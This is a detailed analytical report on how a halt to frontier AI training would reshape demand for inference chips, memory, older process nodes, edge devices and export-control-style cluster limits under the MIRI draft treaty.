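The most specialised chips have a single model's weights built into the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto start-up that AMD agreed to buy in August (AMD, 2026), has made HC1, which runs only Llama 3.1 8B. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AMD出手收购Taalas*, 2026), the weights sit in read-only memory, while SRAM holds the KV cache and any fine-tuning. The chip has no HBM. Taalas says it produces almost 17,000 tokens per second for one user, whereas an H100 could produce at most about 210 with 16-bit weights. heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls HC1 a technology demonstrator, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model.

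The obvious drawback is that a new model needs a new chip, though Taalas says this is less expensive than it sounds. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and preparing a new version for the factory takes about two months, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Buyers can also adapt the built-in model with low-rank fine-tuning, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026).

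A halt would weaken the main objection to hardwiring a model into a chip, since today's best models could remain the best for years. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the costs of an unbuilt 16-chip system with OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss model wired into it. The first version would cost $184 million, and each new set of weights another $44.3 million. Owning the system for three years would cost $274.8 million with yearly updates, or about a third less, $186.2 million, if the model never changed. The estimated initial design cost rises with model size, from $38 million for an 8-billion-parameter model to $462 million for a trillion-parameter one.

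Liu and colleagues' comparison with GPUs is much less convincing. They calculate that the hardwired system would deliver 8.6 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s if it were updated yearly, and 12.7 times as many if it were never updated. But they credit each H100 with only 45 tokens per second, which looks like the speed for a single user. The H100s would match the hardwired system if batching raised that to about 390 tokens per second with yearly updates, or about 570 without. Gains of that size are plausible, since batching raised one small model's throughput 34-fold in Recasens and colleagues' tests. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues charge the whole design cost to one small installation, and a buyer who needed many copies could spread it further.

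A fall in orders would sharply raise the unit cost of chips made in small runs. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimated in 2025 that a proposed chip with a 7-billion-parameter model built in would cost $190 in a run of 100,000 and $415 in a run of 10,000. If both runs shrank by 42%, the unit costs would rise to about $208 and $596.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chip with its weights built in still has to move the KV cache for every token. Liu and colleagues put HBM beside each of their chips to hold caches that outgrow the SRAM. A hardwired chip for long conversations might therefore need less HBM than a GPU, but it could still need some.

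A halt would not stop all training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is below the MIRI draft's ceiling, so companies could still train better models of that size with approval, and a chip with a model that size built in, like HC1, could soon be out of date. The largest models would be safer to build into chips because nobody could legally train a successor at the same scale. But they are also the most expensive to build in, and the buyer would lose the most if governments lifted the halt early.

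Hardwired chips, which have a model built in, would probably work alongside GPUs at first. People familiar with AMD's plans told 凤凰网 that GPUs would handle prefill and Taalas chips would generate the answers. Customers might also test a model on GPUs before ordering hardwired chips for it. Taalas's next chip should hold about 20 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 of them. Under a halt, those chips could stay in service until they wore out, so the factory would lose the repeat orders that new models would otherwise bring.

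Most designers have chosen a less extreme approach. Etched, another start-up, originally built its chip around the transformer, the design behind most language models. By June 2026, its customers were also testing the chip with Mamba, a different design. The technology newsletter damnang2 (2026) argues that chip designers are converging on chips that fix the model's general structure but leave the weights and some operations flexible. A halt would reduce, but not remove, the need for that flexibility.

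### Where the money would go

TSMC makes both of Google's new TPUs on its 3-nanometre processes, and both use HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Jalapeño uses another 3-nanometre TSMC process and HBM4, as does Rubin. A buyer who switched from GPUs to one of these custom chips would still pay for Taiwanese logic and packaging, and mostly South Korean memory.

The amount of silicon could change, though. Ten Rubin GPUs contain 20 large compute dies. Matching their peak 4-bit speed would take 26 Jalapeños, each with one die of similar size, but matching their memory bandwidth would take only 14. TSMC could therefore sell about 30% more large dies for computation-heavy work, or about 30% fewer for decode. HBM orders for decode would change less, because a given bandwidth requires roughly the same amount of HBM on either chip if the memory runs at the same speed.

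Nvidia would be the main loser. In the earlier example, a buyer who replaced a $45,000 GPU with two $12,750 custom chips would save $19,500, mostly out of Nvidia's margin. Part of the $25,500 spent on the custom chips would go to the company that helped design them. Shan and colleagues attribute some of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's. Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which includes networking, more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

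Some of the design revenue could move to Taiwan. Tom's Hardware understands that the American company Broadcom designs Google's 8t training chip and that the Taiwanese company MediaTek designs the 8i. If so, MediaTek would benefit if a halt led Google to buy more 8i chips and fewer 8t chips. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping the 8i, so the division of work is unclear. Amazon's partners include the American company Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

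The larger exceptions are chips that replace HBM with SRAM. As damnang2 points out, the maker of the logic die gets the money for SRAM. Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, so some of the spending that moved from HBM to those chips would stay in South Korea, but SK Hynix would get none of it. TSMC makes Taalas's HC1 on an older 6-nanometre process, so spending that moved from HBM to that chip would go from South Korea to Taiwan. Taiwan could also lose packaging work. Chips from the start-up d-Matrix combine SRAM with cheap LPDDR memory on an ordinary substrate, so they need neither HBM nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

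## Could older process nodes or edge devices do the work?

Older process nodes and edge devices would not take much of the remaining demand in the first years of a training-only halt. Chips made on older nodes can match newer ones in decode when only a few people share a chip, but they fall far behind in prefill and in large services. Edge devices (phones, laptops and desktop PCs running models locally) answer fast enough for one person, but they cannot hold the largest models, and a memory shortage is making them more expensive. Data-centre chips would more plausibly move back from 3 nanometres to 5 or 7 than to 14.

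### What a newer node buys

A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each transistor is faster and uses less power. But its wafers, the silicon discs that the factory cuts into dies, cost more. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares five nodes, with the values for the 12-nanometre node set to 1. The 16- and 12-nanometre nodes belong to the same generation as other manufacturers' 14-nanometre nodes.

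| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

At the same clock speed, power is proportional to energy per operation. Most of the gains from newer nodes came in the earlier steps. Moving from 12 to 7 nanometres cut the cost of a transistor by 38%, while moving from 5 to 3 cut it by only 4% and saved no power. SemiAnalysis finds a somewhat larger saving at 3 nanometres, with 56% more transistors per area for 35% more money, or about 15% off the cost of each transistor. It calls this the weakest gain from a major node in more than 50 years.

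Dollar estimates show wafer prices rising more steeply. *AI chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the price of a wafer at $9,346 for 7 nanometres and $16,988 for 5. A given large chip cost almost as much at 7 nanometres ($233) as at 5 ($238), because the 5-nanometre wafer held nearly twice as many. TrendForce cites two estimates for a 3-nanometre wafer, one of about $20,000 and one of $25,000 to $27,000.

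Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC told customers it would raise prices for 7 nanometres and everything newer. A designer who wanted to avoid the increases would have to use a node older than 7 nanometres, well behind the newest.

### Decode leaves fast logic idle

The main argument for older nodes is that decode cannot use most of what a newer node offers. *Defying Moore* models this by splitting a job into parts limited by computation, memory bandwidth or delays. A 3-nanometre die has room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits as a 12-nanometre die of the same size, and each runs about 2.2 times as fast, so the part limited by computation speeds up 14.5-fold. The part limited by bandwidth does not speed up, because the memory sits outside the die.

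Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes a job that is 64% computation at most 2.9 times as fast overall, and moving from 7 to 3 makes it at most 1.45 times as fast. The 64% figure comes from BERT, an older language model that reads text but does not write answers token by token. Writing answers that way, called decode, depends far more on bandwidth, so it would gain less from a newer node.

The model assumes that an old die can use the same memory as a new one, but a 12-nanometre chip might not be able to run the newest memory at full speed. The article's example is HBM2, which is several generations behind HBM4.

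Energy follows a similar pattern. *Exstill* (2026) compares published measurements at 45 nanometres with those at a newer node. At the newer node, arithmetic used 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy and small blocks of SRAM used 1.3 to 2.4 times less, but reaching external memory over a conventional connection used the same amount. Moving data takes orders of magnitude more energy than computing with it, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A newer node therefore mostly reduces the smaller part of the energy used in decode.

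GPUs have also improved much less in memory bandwidth per dollar than in computing speed per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, a 16-nanometre GPU from 2016, because it computes roughly 200 times as fast but costs 5.5 times as much. Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold over the same period, from 0.73 to 8 terabytes per second, so bandwidth per dollar only doubled. CSET warned that AI work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more, but it was writing before chatbots made decode such a large share of the work.

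### When an older node is cheaper

Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, use a simple formula for the cost of output:

Cost per million tokens = (purchase price ÷ hours of use + kilowatts × electricity price) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

The cost estimates assume two years of continuous use and electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A server with eight H100s costs $350,000, or $20 an hour, and its 5 kilowatts of electricity add $1 an hour. When it serves DeepSeek-R1 to 16 people at 17 tokens per second each, it produces 0.98 million tokens an hour, at about $21 per million. The comparison is with a server built from Skymizer's HTX-301, a 28-nanometre chip that uses ordinary DDR5 memory.

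| System running DeepSeek-R1 | Price | People served at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skymizer server, 28 nm | $28,000 | 2 | $12 |
| One H100 server | $350,000 | 16 | $21 |
| Cluster of 96 H100s | $4.2 million | Thousands | $0.26 |

Skymizer's older-node chip beats the GPU only when the GPU has few users. With thousands of users, a token from the GPU cluster costs about a fiftieth as much as one from the Skymizer server. Yuan and Long, who argue for Skymizer's chip, present it as a product for telecom sites and companies that want a large model on their own premises. Most of the demand left after a halt would come from large services, which have enough users to fill a GPU cluster.

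This comparison also includes the effects of cheaper memory and Nvidia's profit margin. To isolate the node's effect, suppose a 3-nanometre chip and a 12-nanometre chip have the same memory and each has an 800-square-millimetre die. At $26,000 a wafer and 64 dies per wafer, the 3-nanometre die costs about $406 before defects. At the ratio in the first table, the 12-nanometre die costs $155. Everything else on each chip costs $10,000 and draws 300 watts, and the 3-nanometre die's arithmetic would draw 800 watts at full speed.

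With a small batch, memory limits both chips to 1,000 tokens per second, which uses 5% of the newer chip's computing power. With a large batch, the newer chip reaches 5,000 tokens per second and uses 25%, the top of the 20 to 25% range that Yuan and Long give for DeepSeek's own clusters. The older chip has about a fourteenth of the computing power, which limits it to about 1,380 tokens per second.

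| Batch | Years of use | 3 nm, cost per million tokens | 12 nm, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 18.4¢ | 18.3¢ |
| Small | 5 | 8.5¢ | 8.6¢ |
| Large | 2 | 3.9¢ | 13.4¢ |
| Large | 5 | 1.9¢ | 6.4¢ |

The older node costs less only in the first row, and by less than 1%. The die is such a small part of the chip's cost that even a free die would save only about $400. Longer use favours the newer node because electricity becomes a larger share of the cost, and a halt would probably lead owners to keep their chips longer.

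A 7-nanometre die would perform much better than a 12-nanometre one. By the same scaling factors, it would have about a fifth of the 3-nanometre die's computing power, which is nearly enough for the large batch. A 5-nanometre die would have more than half. A company designing a chip only for decode could use either without losing much performance. Prefill is limited by computation, so an older die would be slower there in proportion to its lower computing power.

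### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

The other argument for older nodes concerns chips that keep the model in SRAM. TSMC's SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). TSMC lists the same cell size for 2 nanometres. SRAM density at 2 nanometres still improved by about 10%, as LaPedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, so the gain must have come from the circuits around the cells.

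WikiChip Fuse works through an example of a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM.

| Node | Whole chip | SRAM area | SRAM share of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 255 mm² | 45 mm² | 18% |
| 5 nm | 56 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 22% |
| 3 nm | 44 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 29% |

Given these areas and the wafer prices in *Defying Moore*, an amount of SRAM that costs $100 at 16 nanometres would cost about $59 at 5 nanometres and $73 at 3. A chip full of SRAM is therefore cheapest at 5 nanometres, which is a reason to avoid the leading edge but not to go back to 14.

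Groq's first chip, made at 14 nanometres, was very fast for a single user because its bandwidth was high for its computing power. But it had only 230 megabytes of SRAM and no external memory, and Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1, at about 400 gigabytes, would need around 1,700 of the chips. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of accelerators has to count all the chips a model needs, because operators must spread a model over many chips when each has little memory. Groq's current chip, which Nvidia sells, has about twice as much SRAM and still works best beside GPUs.

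### Scarce power and Chinese factories

Many data centres cannot get as much electricity as they want, and older nodes would produce fewer tokens from the same supply. In the example above, a site with fixed power that used 12-nanometre chips would produce about 13% fewer tokens when running small batches and 68% fewer when running large ones. AI supercomputers' computing power per watt has risen 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of newer chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A halt would ease the power shortage while chips sat idle, but growing inference would use up both the spare power and the spare chips.

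China is the one large market that already depends on older processes, because American export controls keep out the newest chipmaking machines. Epoch AI estimates that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor used two of about 665.

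Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which gives Nvidia 3.4 times as much computation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The equal bandwidth per dollar is the best real evidence that an older process can compete in decode, although it rests on a guessed price, and Nvidia's better software gets more out of its hardware. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to deliver less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

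### How fast a phone or laptop can answer

During decode for one user, a local device rereads all the model's weights for every token, so its top speed is its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size in bytes. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 38 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An Apple M4 Max reading 400 gigabytes per second could generate 10 to 11 tokens per second, and an H100 about 90.

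A flagship phone has 64 data lines to its memory, each carrying up to about 10.7 billion bits per second, for a total of roughly 85 gigabytes per second. The other devices' specifications come from Yuan and Long, whose figures for the RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, imply a memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes per second.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | 8B model (4 GB) | 31B model (15.5 GB) | 70B model (38 GB) |
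|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 8–12 GB | 85 GB/s | 21 tokens/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| RTX Spark laptop | 128 GB | 300 GB/s | 75 | 19 | 8 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 96 GB | 819 GB/s | 205 | 53 | 22 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 448 | 115 | Does not fit |

These are upper limits for short conversations. With 32,000 tokens of conversation, the KV cache of Llama 3 8B adds 4.2 gigabytes, which would halve the phone's speed and use up the memory of a phone with 8 gigabytes. Reasoning models are slow even on short prompts. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the user would wait four minutes.

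Mixture-of-experts models run faster than dense models of the same size because a device reads only the experts it needs for each token. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the RTX Spark laptop could reach about 115 tokens per second. The harder problem with such models is fitting all the experts in memory.

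### What fits, and what people would give up

The largest models do not fit on any of these devices. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight. Apple's 512-gigabyte Mac Studio could hold it, but Apple withdrew the 128-, 256- and 512-gigabyte versions during the 2026 memory shortage. A phone can hold a model only about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, and a good graphics card can hold one about a twentieth the size.

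A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. A well-trained small model may summarise an email as well as a large one, while a frontier model is worth its price for long coding jobs and hard reasoning. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* claims that consumer hardware can handle 70 to 80% of companies' AI workloads. However, the paper argues for local inference, and it bases this figure on a calculation of speed, which cannot show whether the answers would be good enough.

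Even if the figure is right, it probably overstates the effect on chip demand, because the easy tasks are also the short ones. Suppose three quarters of requests are easy, and a hard request takes 20 times as much computation as an easy one. Moving every easy request to a local device would remove only 13% of the computation from data centres.

A halt would gradually narrow the gap in ability. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations, a company could still train an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run at the ceiling would match one of 10^26 operations after about four years. This assumes the improvements work in models small enough for a laptop, and some may not.

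### One user per chip

Local chips are idle most of the time, and when they do run, they use only a small fraction of their computing power because each normally serves one user. Yuan and Long calculate that keeping the arithmetic units busy in 4-bit decode would take 117 simultaneous users on an RTX 5090 and 208 on an RTX Spark.

Memory is the more serious waste. If a million people each keep a 4-gigabyte model on their own device, the copies take up 4 million gigabytes. If 1% of those people use the model at any moment, a data centre would have to serve 10,000 conversations at once. An H100 can hold 61 conversations of 8,000 tokens with Llama 3 8B, so 164 H100s would be enough, with about 13,000 gigabytes of HBM in total. Running the model on devices therefore takes about 300 times as much memory, though the owners would have bought much of it anyway for other apps.

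Local devices have no advantage in electricity cost either. A laptop that drew 60 watts and generated 10.5 tokens per second would take 26 hours to produce a million tokens and use 32 cents of electricity at Yuan and Long's price. Their 96-GPU cluster produces a million tokens from a much larger model for 26 cents, including the cost of the chips.

The laptop's owner faces different prices. She has already paid for the machine, while a cloud service could charge her a retail price of several dollars per million tokens. For heavy users whose tasks a small model can handle, local inference can be cheaper even though it uses far more hardware.

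Privacy is a stronger reason to run a model locally, since a lawyer's or patient's documents never have to leave the device. A local model also works without a network connection, which matters in a car or on a factory floor. Whether it responds faster depends on the length of the prompt. With a short question, a local device avoids the network delay and any queue at the data centre. But prefill for a 10,000-token prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model requires 1.6 × 10^14 operations, which would take at least 1.3 seconds on an RTX Spark and 0.16 seconds on an H100.

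### The memory shortage

AI data centres and consumer devices use memory from the same factories, and in 2026 demand from data centres left less memory for consumer devices. The market research firm IDC reported in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, the largest fall on record. IDC estimated that memory costs had risen about 350% since the previous year. Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, reported a similar fall in PC shipments over 12 months.

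IDC predicts in its December forecast that conditions will worsen. The figures below are from Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, and Faisal (2026), *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | 180 million |
| Average phone price | $455 (implied) | $586 | $682 |
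| PCs shipped | 296 million (implied) | 255 million | 227 million |

Some manufacturers are also putting less memory into each device. A phone that had 12 gigabytes a year earlier might now have 8 at the same price, according to an IDC forecast in iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. If the operating system and other apps take 5 gigabytes, the space left for a model falls from 7 gigabytes to 3, and an 8-billion-parameter model no longer fits.

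HBM takes many more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, TechInsights analysts explained in September (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). It therefore makes the memory shortage worse than its capacity in gigabytes would suggest. Each gigabyte of HBM that nobody ordered would free enough wafers for more than a gigabyte of phone or PC memory.

How much memory a halt would free depends on how fast inference grew. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the world's memory capacity. The projection below uses the earlier model of chip orders and assumes that AI hardware needs the same memory per unit of computing power as in the year before the halt.

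| First year of the halt | AI orders compared with the year before | Memory left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Broad halt, inference grows 2.5-fold | +47% | Less than before |
| Narrow halt, inference grows 1.5-fold | −27% | +27% |
| Broad halt, inference grows 1.5-fold | −78% | +78% |

Phone makers might get some relief even in the first case, where AI companies would otherwise still order more than they had the year before. If every buyer moved from the B300 to Rubin, which has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM and 2.6 times the 4-bit speed, AI demand for HBM would fall by 43%. Growth in the ordinary memory and flash that store old conversations would offset part of this fall.

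Relief would also take time. AI customers hold multi-year supply agreements, though memory makers have been willing to reopen them. Lee (2026), in *Memory price relief for PC brands is expected to be temporary*, reported in July that suppliers were renegotiating HBM contracts. Without a halt, IDC expects little relief before the second half of 2028, when new factories open. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) notes that much of the new factories' output will go to AI and server customers first.

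Cheaper memory might not revive PC and phone sales. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if AI cools off. In IDC's March forecast, quoted by Tom's Hardware, analyst Jitesh Ubrani said prices were unlikely to return to 2025 levels even after they eased. People who have learned to keep their phones longer may continue to do so. But a sudden halt would be a much larger shock than these forecasts cover, and in the third case above it could turn the shortage into a glut.

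### How much each route could take

Processes of 7 nanometres and older would probably supply less than 5% of new inference capacity in the first year of a halt, nearly all of it in China. Outside China, one of the main reasons to use them is that TSMC's best factories and the HBM suppliers have little spare capacity, and a halt would weaken that reason. Chip designers are more likely to stay at 5 nanometres for another generation, especially for decode chips, because moving to 3 nanometres brings so little benefit. TSMC would keep those orders but earn less per wafer.

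In the first year, edge devices might take over 2 to 5% of the computation that data centres would otherwise do, and perhaps 10% after several years if memory became cheap and small models kept improving. These are guesses based on the 13% in the example above and on how few people own a device with enough memory.

Even a small shift of inference to local devices would matter to makers of data-centre chips, because it would come entirely out of new orders. Under a broad halt with inference growing 2.5-fold, moving 5% of inference to local devices would cut first-year orders for data-centre chips by about 11%. Device makers would gain much less than that in sales, since most people who ran a model locally would use a phone or laptop they had bought for other reasons.

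## How would the halt's own rules shape the chips that sell?

Chip companies design products around the specifications that the law restricts. American export controls on computing power led Nvidia to make the H20, a slower chip with plenty of fast memory that suited inference very well. The MIRI draft would have little effect on which existing chips large data centres bought, but it would restrict the design of better chips and could cap total production. A tight cap would reduce suppliers' orders far more than the limits on training would.

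### How export controls produced an inference chip

The American rules rated a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840. The rules also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die. Neither measure counted memory.

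Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that the rules allowed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes it as about six times less powerful than the later H200. But it had 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80, and about 20% more memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the rules barred from China. That is what one would expect if memory bandwidth sets the speed of decode.

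ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. An H100 sold for around $31,000 at the time, so Nvidia seems to have borne most of the cost of selling H20s instead. HBM makers lost nothing per chip, and TSMC probably lost little, since each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have gone to an H100 or a newer GPU.

The Institute for Progress suggested that the government close the gap either by controlling any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that was already controlled when sold separately, or by adding a limit on memory bandwidth. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government considered H20 exports a breach of a different rule, which forbade supplying Chinese supercomputers. This limit on clusters stopped the H20 even though the chip met the limits on individual chips. By the institute's estimate, a data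 centre could hold about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the three buyers would have needed around 500 separate sites to stay below that threshold.

Memory bandwidth became a criterion for export licensing in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that other advanced chips still face a presumption of denial in most circumstances. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 is at about three quarters of each limit, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, is within 1% of the TPP limit.

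The new rule loosened the controls overall. The H20 had been the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, and Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let them buy just under a million H200s. But the rule makes another chip like the H20 unlikely. A designer who gives up computing power can no longer add unlimited memory speed in return, and the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared. It also limits shipments of each product to China to half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

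The H20 was a side product, since Nvidia could sell its fastest chips almost everywhere else. A worldwide halt would apply to Nvidia's main market too, which would give chip designers a much stronger reason to fit their products to the rules.

### What the draft would monitor

Scher and colleagues would give owners 120 days to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would then have to accept continuous monitoring. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would count as a cluster, as would three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building.

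Large inference services are already thousands of times this size, and they could keep their chips and buildings. The threshold would give them no reason to prefer one chip to another. It would matter more to a hospital or small company that wanted its own server without inspections.

The draft counts every chip made at 28 nanometres or below as advanced, so making an accelerator at 14 nanometres instead of 3 would not change the rules it faces. Skymizer's 28-nanometre decode chip would also count as advanced.

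Inspectors would follow AI chips from the fabrication of HBM and logic through testing, packaging and assembly to the data centre. Plants they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. This would probably favour TSMC. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Testing and packaging firms with many small sites would be harder to monitor and might lose work to larger competitors.

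The draft would also slow the trade in used hardware. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, and they would need permission to salvage parts from scrapped ones. Companies with idle training chips would find it easier to rent them out remotely than to sell them, which would help the big cloud companies.

Once chips were in use, the technical body could limit their calculating speed, their memory bandwidth or the links between them. Training needs much faster links than inference, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to running models. Slow links between racks would mainly hurt companies that sell networks for very large clusters, but slow links inside racks would also hurt inference, because chips that share a large model exchange data for every token. Limiting memory bandwidth would suit a training-only halt poorly, because it would slow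 decode almost in proportion but slow training much less.

### The 1,280-gigabyte limit

The original definition of a cluster counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added memory. A cluster must now also be declared if its accelerators together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The computing limit for a cluster is 16 times the H100's TPP, or 253,440. Gupta and Mugazambi list the TPU 8i at 10.1 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,400. A cluster could therefore hold six TPU 8i chips under the computing limit, but only four under the memory limit. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using Rubin and MI455X specifications from the Tom's Hardware article *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

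| Chip | TPP | Memory | Most chips by computing power | Most chips by memory | Most under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 50,400 | 216 GB | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 40,400 | 288 GB | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 1 | 4 | 1 |
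| AMD MI455X | 160,000 | 432 GB | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The amendment's memory limit affects chips with a lot of memory for their computing power, which are often the best ones for decode. Eight MI325Xs, a normal number for one server, reach 66% of the computing limit but 160% of the memory limit. A company could have kept that server undeclared under the original definition but not under the new one. The amendment makes no difference to the newest GPUs, because they reach the computing limit first.

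For Google's pair, the amendment removes most of the inference chip's advantage in small clusters. Going from six 8i chips to four cuts their combined memory bandwidth from 51.6 terabytes per second to 34.4, barely more than the 32.6 of five 8t chips. To use up the compute and memory allowances at the same time, a chip would need about 5 gigabytes of memory per 1,000 TPP, the same proportion as the H100. The 8t has 4.3 and the 8i has 7.1, so the training chip fits the amended definition better.

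heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* casts doubt on the 8i's figures. It rates a pod of 1,152 chips at 11.6 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or about 10.1 petaflops per chip. That would double the 8i's TPP, so only three chips would stay below the computing limit and the memory limit would have no effect. The 8-bit label is probably a mistake. The article calls the 8t, at 12.6 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, about 25% faster than the 8i, which is true only if both figures use the same format. If the label were right, the 8i would also have less memory per unit of computing power than the 8t, but ServeTheHome reports that Google's presenters said at Hot Chips that inference needs more.

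The amendment's wording would also affect which chips sell. MIRI describes the limit as one on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the legal text says "accelerator memory". A limit on HBM alone would encourage small buyers to choose cards with LPDDR, such as Qualcomm's AI200. If the limit covered all accelerator memory, a second AI200 would take a server over it, because each card has 768 gigabytes. A single GPU with eight stacks of high-bandwidth flash might exceed it too. Buyers would then want the most bandwidth per gigabyte, which would favour HBM over LPDDR and SRAM over both.

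A lower threshold would affect more products. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has an earlier version of the treaty with the same 16-H100 threshold, and notes that this is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. At the book's limit of eight H100s, the computing limit would be 126,720. A single Rubin would exceed that, so Nvidia could sell its main product only to declared sites.

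However, these thresholds would probably have little effect on total orders. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity would have to declare nearly all of it under any of these definitions.

### Restrictions on better chips

The draft's research rules could affect suppliers much more. They restrict the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" and advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

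A strict reading of the halt's rules would largely limit buyers to existing chip designs. Companies could keep buying Rubin GPUs and Google's current TPUs, but Amazon might be unable to finish Trainium4. Taalas's next hardwired chip would also be at risk, since its selling point is efficiency. Companies with a finished custom chip would gain, because no faster competitor would make it obsolete. The rules could also stop work on new generations of HBM, and perhaps on new TSMC manufacturing processes, which are also used for phone chips.

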